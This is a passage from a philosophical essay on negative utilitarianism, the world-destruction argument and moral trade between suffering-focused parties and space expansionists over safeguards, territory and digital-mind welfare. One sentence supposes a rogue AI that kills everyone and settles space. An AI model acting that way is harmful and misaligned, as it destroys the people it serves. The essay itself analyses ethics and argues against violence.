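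Monitoring takes more resources, because inspectors need enough computing power to understand the programs they inspect. The amount needed grows with the territory, as it does for guarding idle galaxies. Good research could reduce it, and so could simple rules that make violations easy to spot.

The party has a reason to want nearly every star for itself only if it fears that somebody worse would otherwise take them. Holding a galaxy then prevents the suffering that the other civilisation would have caused there, so the benefit grows roughly in proportion to the number of galaxies held, until the party holds all the territory under threat. This is true whether the rival is an alien civilisation or a reckless faction from Earth. If nobody worse is coming, this benefit disappears, and a party that has finished its research and its rescues has no further use for territory.

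## Whether such a view should try to stop expansion

A party that wants the stars left unused might try to stop anyone from settling them, instead of bargaining with would-be settlers. Critics of negative utilitarianism suspect its supporters of wanting something far worse, the end of all life. They argue that if suffering is all that matters, the best universe has nobody in it, so anyone who could bring that about painlessly ought to do so. Philosophers call this the world-destruction argument. An expansionist who accepts it has a reason to refuse any dealings with suffering-focused people.

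### Smart's ruler

The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised the problem in 1955 against his own view that goods cannot make up for some evils. R. N. Smart gave the famous version in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958). Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. People alive today will suffer somewhat before they die naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart thought this plainly wicked. An ordinary utilitarian can explain why by pointing to the happiness the victims would have had, but a strong negative utilitarian cannot.

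Smart was responding to Popper, who had proposed two other principles alongside reducing suffering: tolerate the tolerant, and resist tyranny. Killing everyone would seem to violate both. Smart replied that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and the weapon would leave no one to suffer it. According to Ord, Popper later answered that Smart's conclusion would probably follow if least suffering were the test of a right act, but that he himself had offered only a rule of thumb for public policy. This defends Popper's own position, but people who do use least suffering as the test can't give the same answer.

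Ord repeats the argument and extends it to ordinary life. He argues that a strong negative utilitarian must believe lives contain more bad than good, and so must also believe that the best health service is typically the one that saves the fewest patients.

The argument assumes that only felt experience can be bad, and that an act is right whenever its outcome is best. A suffering-focused person can reject either assumption. The anonymous *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* (2015) explores a version of negative utilitarianism that counts unsatisfied preferences instead of pain. Nearly everyone wants to go on living and wants humanity to continue, so on this version extinction is a great evil, and only preventing a greater one could justify it.

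But in a large enough future, people's unsatisfied preferences could outweigh those that extinction would thwart. The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* concedes that extinction would then be best in theory and adds, correctly, that every view that counts anything as bad must favour extinction in some imaginable circumstances. In the galaxy of 10²¹ people described earlier, one serious disappointment per person would mean more than a hundred billion disappointments for every person alive today. Counting preferences therefore protects the people of one planet from this conclusion much better than it protects a civilisation that is about to fill a galaxy.

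### Replacing everyone with someone happier

Most philosophers who use the world-destruction argument prefer another theory that judges acts by their results, usually classical utilitarianism. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that classical utilitarianism has a similar implication. Painlessly killing everyone and replacing them with slightly happier beings would increase total well-being, so the theory implies that the killing would be right. Dale Jamieson described this replacement argument in 1984, and Knutsson notes that academics have barely mentioned it since, though they still cite Smart's world-destruction argument.

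In some cases only the classical utilitarian favours the killing. Suppose the present world contains 100 units of happiness and 50 of suffering, and its replacement would contain 300 and 100. Happiness minus suffering would rise from 50 to 200, so the killing is right under classical utilitarianism. But it is wrong under negative utilitarianism, because suffering would double.

Knutsson also thinks the negative utilitarian has the better excuse for killing. People accept killing most readily when it prevents something worse, such as when a vet puts down an animal in agony or a police officer shoots someone who is about to murder a bystander. They hardly ever accept it as a way to create more happiness. This difference is real, but the examples make the negative utilitarian's case look stronger than it is. The animal benefits from its death, and the would-be murderer has made himself a threat.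 Most of the people Smart's ruler would kill are neither in agony nor dangerous, and they want to live.

Another of Knutsson's defences is that little of value would be lost, because most sentient beings on Earth fare badly. He cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged laying hens similar scores, −8 and −7, but gave chickens raised for meat 3 and −8. That 11-point gap suggests that such ratings are too unreliable to justify drastic action.

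Despite the parallel, the two theories are not equally alarming in every respect, because Smart's verdict requires only the suffering that already exists, whereas the replacement argument also requires happier beings to be available. Space settlement might make them available. Knutsson quotes the utilitarian philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who hopes humans will give way to happier successors and imagines a night sky in which every point of light is a blissful robot. Tännsjö may well have a peaceful and gradual change in mind. But if successors could get just 1% more value out of one galaxy of 10²¹ people, the gain would equal 10¹⁹ lives, over a billion times the number of people now alive. If the present population prevented that gain, a strict classical utilitarian would have to treat the loss of that population as small by comparison.

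So the world-destruction argument is a poor reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism. It is still a good reason to doubt both, and anyone who thinks people have a right not to be killed can reject both. Because the argument applies to both views, an expansionist with a strictly linear view cannot treat the suffering-focused side as uniquely dangerous when bargaining over cosmic resources.

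### The button and the real world

Ajantaival separates what a minimalist should think about a magic button from what they should do. The button would end a world instantly, painlessly and with no effects elsewhere. He considers only views on which only experiences can be good or bad for someone and only outcomes matter.

He grants that on such views no world is better than an empty one. But a world full of completely untroubled people is exactly as good, and far more people share that ideal, so he thinks it misleading and needlessly divisive to describe minimalists as aiming at emptiness. The two ideals are equal only if each is certain. An untroubled world could go wrong later, which is impossible for a world that stays empty, so a minimalist who weighs risks would still choose the empty one if offered both.

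The harder case is a nearly perfect paradise with one small problem, like Hurka's world with a toothache. Ajantaival accepts that the minimalist would press the button to end such a world, and he attributes part of the horror at this to status quo bias, as Vinding did with Ord's utopia. He tests for this bias by reversing the choice. Someone who opposes giving patients pain relief can ask whether they would take it away from patients who already had it. Likewise, someone who refuses to end a world can ask whether they would create the same world, starting from that moment, if there would otherwise be nothing.

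The test works if only the resulting experiences matter. Otherwise it removes differences that matter. A world that hasn't been created has no inhabitants whose plans the decision could cut short. People who think that killing wrongs its victim will call this a moral difference, not a bias.

Ajantaival also shows that rival views have strange implications about how worlds should end. An offsetting view implies that a world in which everybody is calm and untroubled forever is worse than one that has a vast period of intense bliss and then ends in hellish suffering, if the bliss is large enough. And any view that counts only pleasure and pain implies that it is better to end a world rich in knowledge and friendship, but without pleasure or pain, than to add one tiny pain to it. Like the replacement argument, these cases challenge every theory that evaluates worlds only by the experiences in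 them.

Unlike pressing the button, real attempts can fail, frighten people and have other consequences. Ajantaival imagines a small group that tries to close all factory farms by force. Even if the whole world ought to close them, the group would probably lose, and it would turn people with more power against its cause. He also warns against the appeal of finishing a job. In one study, participants preferred saving 225 lives out of 300 to saving 230 out of 920, although most agreed on reflection that saving more lives was better. Ending all suffering on Earth appeals for the same reason, but the suffering that a civilisation might spread through space could be vastly greater.

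He concludes that minimalists should adopt strict non-violence in practice. "Minimise suffering" is a bad guide to daily conduct because people easily persuade themselves that their own case is exceptional. A firm rule guards against that and supports a wider culture of respect that makes the worst futures less likely. The rule should hold even where it protects a life containing more bad than good. Pearce, whom Ajantaival quotes, takes nearly the same position and describes himself as almost a pacifist.

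Knutsson doubts that this sort of reply can save a theory. A person trained never to kill may be the best kind of person for reducing suffering, but the theory still implies that killing everyone would be right in some situations. A commitment to non-violence therefore guides how suffering-focused people should behave but does not answer Smart's objection to the theory, although the people they might bargain with care mostly about the behaviour.

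### Adding autonomy

In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) revises the theory itself. He counts two basic needs, to avoid suffering and to direct one's own life, and treats the frustration of either as bad in its own right. He also stops adding everything together. When a choice would reduce the frustration of some by increasing that of others, he draws no verdict from the theory and leaves the case to a wider ethical inquiry.

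These changes resolve the problem Häyry calls the Big Red Button. As long as humankind chooses to continue, people who want to end it have no duty to do so and no authority over those who want to survive. If everybody freely agreed to let the species die out, doing so would be rational but still not a duty. Other animals cannot consent, but they generally try to stay alive, and he would err on the side of respecting that too.

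Häyry does not discuss space settlement, but his view of parenthood suggests what he might say about it. In his account, would-be parents have a claim to run their own lives, but any child they have will suffer and be frustrated without having agreed to it. He finds a strong initial duty not to have children, then defers the final judgement because the needs of parent and child conflict. Settlers who planned to fill a galaxy would be in a similar position, with far more at stake. Häyry also puts the burden of proof on people who want endless material growth, so the settlers would probably have to justify their plan first.

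The revised theory is much less frightening than the one Smart attacked, but it gives no guidance in most of the cases where people need it. B. Contestabile, in a review of Ord's essay, describes a simpler remedy that some philosophers adopt, which is to make human rights a limit on any attempt to improve the world. Supporters of suffering-focused ethics could then campaign against expansion, much as a political party does in a democracy, but they would have to accept the result if they lost.

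### The practical case for cooperation

Even a strict negative utilitarian, with no separate concern for autonomy or rights, may do better by cooperating. The argument has four premises:

- Opposition to expansion has little chance of success.
- The people who develop the technology for expansion will hold most of the power.
- A decent future differs less from no future than from a terrible one.
- Conflict itself raises s-risks.

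**Opposition has little chance of success.** In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay on future suffering, Tomasik expects that somebody will go on developing the technology and that only extreme measures could prevent it. He gives opposition "some small chance" of success but no numerical estimate. Opposition would also have to stop expansion more or less permanently to achieve much, which strengthens his case. At Ord's estimated loss of one part in five billion per year, delaying settlement by a century would put only one part in 50 million of the reachable universe out of reach. Bostrom argued that expansionists lose almost nothing by delay, and for the same reason the suffering-focused party gains almost nothing from it.

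Those who keep building will end up with most of the influence. Tomasik points out that they will tend to be people who want to settle space, since the reluctant will have dropped out. Suffering-focused people who fight them and lose would have little say in later decisions, such as whether to spread wildlife or which simulations to run. Tomasik prefers a good chance of preventing an appreciable part of the suffering to a tiny chance of preventing all of it. Cooperation also does better if expansion turns out to reduce suffering, which he considers roughly 30% likely.

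In the earlier example with a hundred units, a 1% chance of keeping them all idle lowered expected suffering only from 2 units to 1.98. A safeguard with a 50% chance of cutting suffering by 10% would lower it to 1.90. These probabilities are invented, but the chance of stopping expansion would have to reach 5% to match even this rather weak safeguard.

**Decent and terrible futures.** The third premise comes from a passage in the *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* that Ajantaival quotes. In that passage, a decent future is one in which concern for suffering has some influence. Suppose a decent future contains an amount *d* of suffering and a terrible one contains an amount *D*. On the strong view, having no future scores zero, a decent future scores −*d*, and a terrible one scores −*D*, so the premise is true whenever *D* is more than twice *d*.

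That is easy to believe, but it leaves open how likely the terrible future is. Suppose that *d* is 1 and *D* is 100, and that either the decent future or the terrible one will happen. The table gives the share of expected suffering that a party would remove if it could turn every terrible future into a decent one. Preventing both futures would remove 100%.

| Chance of the terrible future | Expected suffering | Share removed |
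|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9 | 91% |
| 1% | 1.99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.099 | 9% |

Making the future decent achieves nearly everything a negative utilitarian could want if terrible futures are fairly likely. But if they are very unlikely, most of the expected suffering lies in the decent futures, and an empty universe would still be far better. So the practical conclusion assumes that a modest number of very bad outcomes account for most of the expected suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes the worst s-risks as much less likely than human extinction. They could still dominate the total if they were bad enough, because a 0.1% chance of a future 100,000 times as bad as the decent one would account for about 99% of the expected suffering. Nobody has good estimates of how likely such futures are or how bad they would be.

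Whether the premise holds also depends on the view. It is most likely to hold on the weak view when a decent future has a positive score, because having no future then ranks between the other two outcomes. Someone with that view would not want to prevent a decent future anyway. On a lexical threshold view, the premise holds if decent futures contain little suffering beyond the threshold. It is less likely to hold under antifrustrationism, since even pleasant lives involve many unsatisfied preferences and *d* could be large.

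It fails on Ryder's painism, because a decent future with one person in the worst possible agony is as bad as a terrible one, and both are worse than nothing. It also fails for anyone who thinks that a single case of torture makes a world unacceptable and that more cases hardly matter. Making the future decent achieves little on these views unless "decent" means free of all agony.

Hostility between groups can encourage the threats and cruelty described earlier, and it can also distract both sides from the worst outcomes, which nearly everybody wants to avoid. In another passage that Ajantaival quotes, the *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* warns that altruists with different ideas of the good could split into factions while greedier people win the race. Tomasik also worries that a few aggressive campaigners could turn "suffering reducer" into a term of abuse, even though most people already care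 about suffering.

If failed opposition makes things worse, a small chance of success is no longer better than nothing. Let *p* be the chance of stopping expansion completely, and let *f* be the fraction by which a failed attempt increases suffering. Opposition reduces expected suffering only if

*p* > *f* / (1 + *f*)

If a failed attempt to stop expansion would increase suffering by 5%, the attempt needs at least a 4.8% chance of success to avoid raising expected suffering. With the 1% chance used above, expected suffering would rise from 2 to about 2.08.

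The size of *f* must depend on what the opponents do. Violence or coercion could easily provoke the hostility described in the argument, but a book or a speech in favour of leaving most galaxies alone probably would not. Tomasik himself thinks it worth discussing whether society wants to settle space at all. The argument therefore rules out fighting the expansionists but gives much weaker reasons against trying to persuade them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* recommends working closely with people who try to prevent extinction. The Center for Reducing Suffering proposes that people with different visions of the future agree to keep a safe distance from the worst ones.

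### Whether an expansionist should trust such a party

An expansionist could accept all of this and still worry that the suffering-focused party would cooperate only while it was weak. Two of the premises depend on that weakness. If the party became strong enough to have a high chance of stopping expansion, the same calculation would favor trying. Even if failure would double the suffering, a better than even chance of success would be enough.

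Tomasik appeals to Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which computer programs repeatedly played a game where each could gain by cheating the other, though both did better if neither cheated than if both did. The most successful programs never cheated first. Tomasik adds that suffering-focused people should be ready to withdraw cooperation temporarily if the other side ignores their concerns. This is sound advice when the parties will meet again and can punish each other, but it gives no protection once one side is so powerful that the other can never retaliate.

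Strict non-violence is meant to outlast such changes, because a person who has absorbed the rule does not keep reconsidering whether to follow it. Knutsson's doubts about trained dispositions apply even more strongly here. Which dispositions do the most good varies with the person and the time, and he thinks it could be best for some leaders to be prepared to break the usual rule when the stakes are vast. An expansionist would fear those leaders most. Häyry's version is easier to trust, because under it other people's choices matter for their own sake and would still matter after its supporters gained power.

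One strategic reason for restraint holds even if the balance of power changes. If the universe is very large, many parties elsewhere may reason the same way as a given party, so its decision to override a weaker rival is evidence that they will override theirs. Knutsson describes this argument, which depends on a disputed form of decision theory that considers what a choice is evidence for as well as what it causes. He thinks a single choice may change a party's expectations about the others only modestly, but that the effect could be large if enough similar parties face high stakes. The argument supports restraint equally well for negative and classical utilitarians.

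Classical utilitarians need such a reason at least as much. A linear expansionist who agrees to safeguards because the other side could cause trouble has a motive to drop them once the other side no longer can. If Tomasik is right that power will pass to the people who build the technology, the expansionist is more likely than the other side to end up in that position.

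## What each side can offer the other

The simplest agreement would divide space between the parties and let each do as it liked with its own part. People who care only about their own surroundings could accept that. But a suffering-focused party cares about suffering wherever it occurs, so even if it owned half the galaxies, it would still object to agony in the other half. To get its neighbours to change what they do, it has to offer them something they want.

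### Why separate territories are not enough

A stratified utopia would divide the cosmos into shells around Earth. The innermost shell would suit everyday wishes, such as raising children or seeing friends, and would resemble the present world without extreme poverty or factory farming. Farther out, people might live for centuries or exist as software. The outermost shells would go to values that can use any amount of matter, and might hold vast numbers of minds in constant bliss. The plan relies on the fact that most everyday wishes concern nearby places and need few resources, while people who want to maximise something usually don't mind where it is and can wait billions of years for it.

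The plan fails when one person's utopia makes the world worse by another person's standards. Someone who sees wild nature as full of suffering gains nothing by moving away from it, and someone who thinks life in a fully managed environment is a kind of torture will object to managing nature to remove that suffering. Supporters of the plan can answer that such conflicts are rare among the values people actually hold. Negative utilitarians who dislike wild nature mostly care about total suffering, including suffering in the far future. They should therefore care much more about distant galaxies than about Earth's forests, and could leave the forests to people who love them.

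That answer may settle the dispute over Earth, but it directs the suffering-focused party to the outer shells, where total utilitarians also want every galaxy. Whether the two can share those shells depends on what the utilitarians build there, because dividing the territory does not help the few miserable minds in an otherwise blissful galaxy.

Tomasik describes two ways to reach an agreement before the first probes leave. Each faction could take a different region, or they could all agree on one compromise payload for every probe. A suffering-focused party should prefer the common payload, because its safeguards would reach every galaxy. A common payload would also remove one way to cheat, since no faction could gain by settling more than its share.

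### Moral trade between opponents

Ord's account of moral trade starts from what would happen without a deal, which he calls the default. Bargaining theorists call it the disagreement point. Neither party will accept a deal it thinks is worse than the default. The parties need not agree about anything else, and even direct opponents can trade if they both value some further thing.

In Ord's example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that fights gun control, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that supports it. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both like. The deal still works if Christopher was going to give $10,000, because he can send $1,000 to Oxfam and give the other $9,000 to his own side. It even works if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective. Christopher then sees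 the two opposing $1,000 donations as equivalent to a single $500 donation for gun control, so he should accept the deal as long as he thinks money does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as with his campaigners.

Groups that lobby for and against interstellar settlement could cancel their spending in the same way and use the money to fund research into whether software can suffer. Neither side would lose ground, because the balance between them would stay the same. Such deals are very rare today. A website called Repledge, set up before the 2012 US presidential election to cancel donations to the two main parties, closed before it carried out any trades. Ord suspects legal difficulties, while Pelc (2025), in *Who’s Afraid of Moral Trade?*, attributes the failure to a lack of funds. Tomasik adds that some donors may give mainly to show which side they are on, which a cancelled donation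 does not do.

Ord divides the main practical obstacle to moral trade into two problems of trust. One is factual trust, which is confidence that the other party will keep its promise. This is harder to establish in moral trade than in a shop, because the promised conduct may go on for years and happen out of sight. Friends may believe each other, and strangers can inspect receipts or put down a deposit that they lose if they break the deal.

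Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party would not have done the same thing anyway. In Ord's earlier example, Victoria has to believe that Paul was not about to become a vegetarian, and Paul himself may not know. The problem arises between friends, who often want to help each other without payment, but not between a greengrocer and his customers, since he clearly would not have given the vegetables away. Contracts cannot solve it, and long agreements make it worse, because it is harder to predict what somebody would otherwise do decades from now than next year.

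Counterfactual trust is a particular problem in bargains over cosmic resources because the two sides share some aims, so each may offer as a concession something it would have done anyway. A classical utilitarian expansionist would adopt the least demanding safeguards even without a deal, and a suffering-focused party that accepts the practical case for cooperation would avoid a fight even without one.

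### What the suffering-focused party has to offer

Tomasik suggests that negative utilitarians could offer stars and planets that they would otherwise control, or have some chance of controlling. On the strong view, such a trade makes sense only if what they get in return prevents at least as much suffering as the trade adds.

The exchange can still be good if the expansionist accepts safeguards on its whole territory. In the earlier example of a hundred units of resources, if the suffering-focused party keeps ten idle, the expansionist uses 90 and causes 1.8 units of suffering. If the party instead hands over its ten units in return for the rule that cuts suffering by 90% and happiness by 3%, suffering falls to 0.2, and happiness rises from the output of 90 unregulated units to that of 97. If the rule covered only the ten transferred units, suffering would rise slightly, to 1.82.

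The suffering-focused side can give up less by offering political support than by offering territory. Ord points to small parties that hold the balance of power in a parliament and support several government bills in exchange for the one policy they care about most. Suffering-focused representatives could vote with the expansionists on who may own a region or which region to settle first, since such questions may barely affect total suffering. But votes are valuable only when they might change the result. In the 2000 US election, some Ralph Nader supporters in closely contested states agreed to vote for Al Gore, while Gore supporters in safe states voted for Nader in return. A minority facing a large, united expansionist majority would have nothing to gain from offering its votes, because they could not change the result.

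The party could also stop opposing expansion. Tomasik makes roughly this offer on his own behalf. He says he has serious reservations about space colonisation but is willing to let others pursue it, and hopes they will maintain safeguards in return. Both sides gain only if the safeguards prevent more suffering than the opposition would have, and the expansionists lose less by maintaining them than they would have lost to the opposition. Bostrom's and Ord's figures imply that expansionists lose very little from delay alone, so they should make concessions mainly to avoid the risk of a permanent ban.

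However, the offer is hard to make convincing. An expansionist who knows the arguments against fighting will suspect that a sensible suffering-focused party would not have fought anyway. An organisation also can't promise that others will stay quiet, because if it drops its campaign, its disappointed members can start another.

A promise by the suffering-focused party to stop arguing would also be a mistake for both sides. Tomasik distinguishes persuasion by evidence and clear thought experiments, which open-minded people welcome, from persuasion by smears and deceptive images. Critics who point out that a plan would create suffering help any expansionist who wants to know. The suffering-focused party should therefore offer to give up obstruction and underhanded campaigning, but keep its right to publish the case against expansion.

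If Bostrom is right that extinction risk matters far more than delay, help in preventing extinction may be the most valuable thing the party can offer a total utilitarian. On the strong view this help has a real drawback, because survival makes settlement possible. Suppose the party's help raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%. Expected suffering and the expected value of the future to the expansionist then both rise by 1.25%. A safeguard that prevents more than about 1.2% of the suffering and reduces the value by less than about 1.2% would leave both sides better off. Many safeguards should meet that standard. A small group is unlikely to change the odds by a whole percentage point, but the same reasoning applies to smaller changes, with safeguards that sacrifice correspondingly less value.

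The party could give some of this help without sacrificing its own goals. A rogue AI that killed everyone might then settle space with even less concern for suffering than people have, in which case preventing the disaster would not mean giving up an empty universe. But the party would then have its own reasons to help, and the expansionist would have little reason to offer anything in return.

Research has the same drawback when used as a bargaining chip. The suffering-focused party already wants to find out which computations suffer and how to replace them, so offering to do this work is close to asking for funding. An expansionist that mildly dislikes suffering might still agree. Ord observes that donors often pay a charity's staff to do good more efficiently than the donors could themselves. Suffering-focused researchers could play the same role.

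Monitoring is more useful to expansionists who distrust one another. Suffering-focused inspectors, who have no plans to use the stars themselves, might seem less biased than a rival's inspectors. But if the penalty for breaking a rule were to leave a star idle, they would gain from every violation they reported. A better penalty would be to give the star to a more careful expansionist.

### What an expansionist has to offer

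How much an expansionist loses by making each concession depends on what they want the resources for. The table compares two kinds of people who might want to settle space.

| Concession | Someone who wants as many happy minds as possible | Someone who wants to spread wild nature |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing painful computations | Loses a little, if painless methods work nearly as well | Loses almost nothing |
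| Not spreading wildlife | Loses almost nothing | Loses most of what they want |
| Welfare standards for created minds | Loses little, since the minds are meant to be happy | Loses little, unless the standards cover animals |
| A protected reserve of idle resources | Loses value in proportion to its size | Loses little, if a few living planets are enough |
| A cap on total scale | Loses everything above the cap | Loses little, if the cap leaves room for those planets |

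In Tomasik's example, a robotics company wants to keep using a painful training algorithm, and robot welfarists want to ban it. They settle on an ethics committee that allows the algorithm only where the company shows a clear need. If the committee were strict, someone who wants to minimise total suffering would get most of what they wanted. The deal would be worth much less to them if the committee counted any loss of profit as a clear need.

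Wildlife is harder to bargain over. Tomasik imagines animal welfarists offering to remove only 60% of suffering wild animals, starting with those that deep ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robots and simulations that leave out the painful parts. Both sides might prefer this to an even chance of total victory or total defeat. The compromise works because many ecologists care more about diversity and large animals than about the number of animals. But robots will not satisfy everyone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that he was glad to know there were predators in his woods and would be less satisfied with "robot beasties."

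On lifeless planets, there would be no life to remove. Ecologists who want diversity might accept a few living worlds instead of millions, and expansionists who want digital minds would rather turn the planets into computers anyway.

Forethought expects that a minority who care about digital minds could bargain for much better treatment of them, even if most people care little, as long as the improvement takes few resources. A standard that no mind's experience may ever fall below neutral would give strong negative utilitarians everything they wanted from a galaxy, and leave its owner free to fill it with bliss. Tranquilists would ask for more, because they want minds that never crave a change, and so would antifrustrationists, who want every preference a mind has to be satisfied. All three groups would have to agree on a standard before they could negotiate for it together.

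Strict standards against suffering would require a large sacrifice from anyone who wants people with ordinary human psychology, which includes grief, boredom and disappointment. In a stratified utopia, those people live in the inner shells. The outer shells, which hold nearly all the resources, would contain minds designed for happiness, so a strict standard would require the least sacrifice there.

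An idle reserve is a poor basis for trade with a linear expansionist. Forethought lists "nothingness" among the aims that would be bad or valueless even if everybody shared them, and many expansionists would presumably agree. They would find a cap on total scale even harder to accept, since it would also stop them from using any new territory that better spacecraft could reach. People with satiable values could accept either the reserve or the cap quite easily. Those who want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way might promise to leave every other galaxy alone. But they had no plans for those galaxies, so the promise is worth little unless total utilitarians make it too.

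Expansionists may also want safeguards in each other's territory. Suppose that a million owners each hold a galaxy, and that adopting a safeguard reduces the galaxy's value to its owner by 1%. Each owner dislikes suffering slightly, and would give up 0.001% of their galaxy's value to have the safeguard in any one galaxy. No owner would adopt it alone. If all of them adopt it, each loses 1% of their galaxy's value and gains the equivalent of ten galaxies.

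Each owner would be even better off if everyone else complied and they did not. Forethought's work on moral public goods finds this free-rider problem surprisingly hard to solve by voluntary contract, even with advanced technology. Owners might even alter their own minds to stop wanting the shared good, so that they had no reason to contribute to it. Governments have usually solved such problems by making everyone contribute. A suffering-focused party might therefore achieve more by bargaining over the laws that bind all owners than by approaching owners one at a time.

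### Paying for a cleaner method

Tomasik's comparison of suffering with pollution draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people who harm one another have reasons to negotiate, and that the harmed party may end up paying. Suppose a factory's smoke does $3,000 of damage to a neighbour and a filter would cost $1,000. If the law lets the factory pollute, the neighbour can pay the owner between $1,000 and $3,000 to install the filter, and both gain. If the law gives the neighbour a right to clean air, the owner still installs the filter, but at the factory's expense.

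The same reasoning applies to painful algorithms. If expansionists may run any algorithms they like, negative utilitarians have to offer them something, such as stars, to switch to painless ones that use slightly more resources. If a law already forbids painful algorithms, expansionists have to offer something to get an exception.

Coase's result requires clear property rights and negotiations that cost nothing, as Harstad (2012) explains in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*. Neither condition holds for suffering in software. No law establishes who may create a mind that suffers, and nobody knows how to measure the suffering. The result also assumes that the harmed party can afford to pay. A neighbour with $500 cannot buy a $1,000 filter however much damage the smoke does, and a suffering-focused party with no stars and no political influence likewise cannot pay for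 safeguards. Such a party may get them only if the law protects created minds from the start.

### When somebody else moves in

Forethought gives the example of buying a caged bird to set it free. The bird escapes, but the seller can use the money to catch another. Paying one user to abstain often fails in a similar way because somebody else takes their place.

Harstad studies this problem for fossil fuels. If a group of countries agrees to burn less coal, the world price falls and other countries burn more. If the group mines less, the price rises and others mine more. Economists call this carbon leakage. Most estimates suggest that it undoes 5% to 25% of the reduction, but one long-run study found that it could reach 130%, which would raise total emissions.

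Harstad's solution is for the group to buy foreign coal deposits and leave the coal in the ground, starting with deposits that are barely worth mining. Suppose coal sells for $100 a ton and a deposit costs $95 a ton to mine. The owner makes only $5 a ton, so will sell the deposit cheaply, although its coal would do as much damage as coal from a more profitable mine. Once the group has bought all such deposits, other countries have none left that a slightly higher price would make worth mining, so the group can reduce its own output without causing an increase elsewhere. In Harstad's model this produces the best possible result, even though some countries never join the agreement.

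Transactions of this kind have taken place. In 1987, Conservation International and a foundation bought $650,000 of Bolivia's foreign debt for $100,000, in exchange for the protection of nearly four million acres of forest and grassland. Pelc counts more than 140 such debt-for-nature swaps since then.

If a suffering-focused party pays one expansionist to avoid a galaxy, another could still settle it, so the party needs an exclusive claim to the galaxy or an agreement with everyone who could reach it. Safeguards can fail in the same way. If one company gives up a painful training method and has to charge more for its robots, customers will buy from rivals that still use it.

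The advice to start with whatever is barely worth using is harder to apply to galaxies than to coal. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right that probes take very few resources, almost every reachable galaxy would be worth far more than the resources needed to reach it, and its owner would want a lot in exchange. Owners might accept less for a few galaxies at the edge of reach, because the probes would arrive late or might fail. But unlike a ton of coal, which does the same damage however much it costs to mine, a galaxy that supports little computing probably also produces little suffering.

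A closer equivalent of the cheap coal deposit is a method that causes suffering but saves its user almost nothing. The user would give it up for a small payment, however great the suffering. A party with limited means should therefore pay users everywhere to give up such methods before it buys any galaxies.

Harstad prefers to trade deposits because they are physical things with known locations, unlike emissions, which are hard to measure. Galaxies share this advantage, since it is much easier to tell whether someone has settled a galaxy than whether the software running there suffers. But galaxies are also what a linear expansionist least wants to give up. The concessions they would make more readily, such as preventing suffering in their software, are the hardest to check, even without the delays that distance adds to inspection.

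Harstad also lists ways the purchases could fail. A country that has sold a deposit might seize it back, so it would be safer to lease the deposit and pay only while it stays untouched. Buyers may also wait for one another to pay. Both problems would arise in space. Leasing would suit a suffering-focused party only if it could keep paying for as long as the galaxy could be used.

### Lexical views and sacred values

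Someone with a lexical view can accept any deal that reduces expected agony, though they will not accept more agony in return for any amount of happiness. If there would be a thousand victims without a deal and a hundred with one, they would favour the deal. They would also give up comfort, wealth or happy lives to get it, because they rank preventing agony above all of these.

A binding norm like Ohlsson's is a bigger obstacle. Someone who thinks they must never take part in causing unbearable suffering may refuse to hand over a star if the new owner will use it partly for computing that causes such suffering, even if the deal reduces total suffering. Ord argues that people with such constraints can still trade, as long as their own side of the bargain respects the constraint. They could offer votes on unrelated questions or help with preventing a rogue AI. Their strictness may even make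 them better trading partners. A person who thinks it is always wrong to break a promise is easier to trust than a consequentialist, who under most versions of consequentialism should break the deal if that would do more good and nobody would find out.

Coase's reasoning led the economist J. H. Dales to propose in 1968 that governments sell a fixed number of rights to pollute. A similar scheme could sell a fixed number of rights to run painful computations, and so remove suffering wherever that was cheapest. A strong negative utilitarian might support it. Plenty of others would be appalled by a market in permission to torture, even if it led to less torture. Many people who have never heard of lexical views treat some values as sacred and refuse to weigh them against money or other ordinary goods.

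Tomasik reports that offering people money for a sacred value tends to make them less willing to compromise, but that they are more willing to give up one sacred value in return for another. This is encouraging because expansionists also have sacred values, such as the survival of humanity, which is sacred to many people. An agreement in which one side helps prevent extinction and the other bans the torture of created minds might be acceptable to people who would reject an offer of stars. Ord suggests that a special currency, usable only for moral services, might also reduce people's discomfort.

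Pelc tested how willing people are to make moral trades by asking 2,244 Americans to imagine a deal like Rebecca and Christopher's. Each participant had $100 for a political cause, and a stranger had $100 for the opposing one. They could agree to give both sums to a charity the participant had chosen, such as a children's hospital. 86.2% accepted when the causes were the Democratic and Republican parties, and 73% accepted when they were for and against abortion rights. People with strong views were less willing, but most still supported the trade.

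These figures probably overstate how readily people would bargain over cosmic suffering. The money was imaginary, almost everyone likes children's hospitals, and participants did not have to permit anything they thought monstrous. The lower figure for abortion suggests that willingness falls as the moral stakes rise. In a second experiment, with 2,139 people in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, Pelc varied how committed the stranger was to the opposing party. Participants were no more willing to deal with a committed opponent, although in theory such a person is the better partner because they give up more. The most common worry across the two experiments was whether the other side would keep its word, followed by discomfort at treating beliefs as something to sell.

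Some participants in the first experiment read beforehand about how members of Congress trade votes. Pelc expected this to make moral trade seem normal, but it made people less willing to trade. The effect was strongest among those who judge acts by duty and disappeared among those who judge them by results. Most writers who discuss bargains over cosmic resources belong to the second group, so they may underestimate how strongly everyone else would object to openly trading cosmic resources for safeguards against suffering.

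## How good a deal a suffering-focused party could get

An agreement can benefit both sides and still be much better for one than for the other. If an expansionist would adopt even strict safeguards in return for ten galaxies, a suffering-focused party that settles for weak ones has bargained badly. Economists have proposed rules for which mutually beneficial agreement two bargainers should choose. Applying these rules to a few invented numbers gives a rough idea of how much suffering a small party could prevent by trading.

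### Two bargaining solutions

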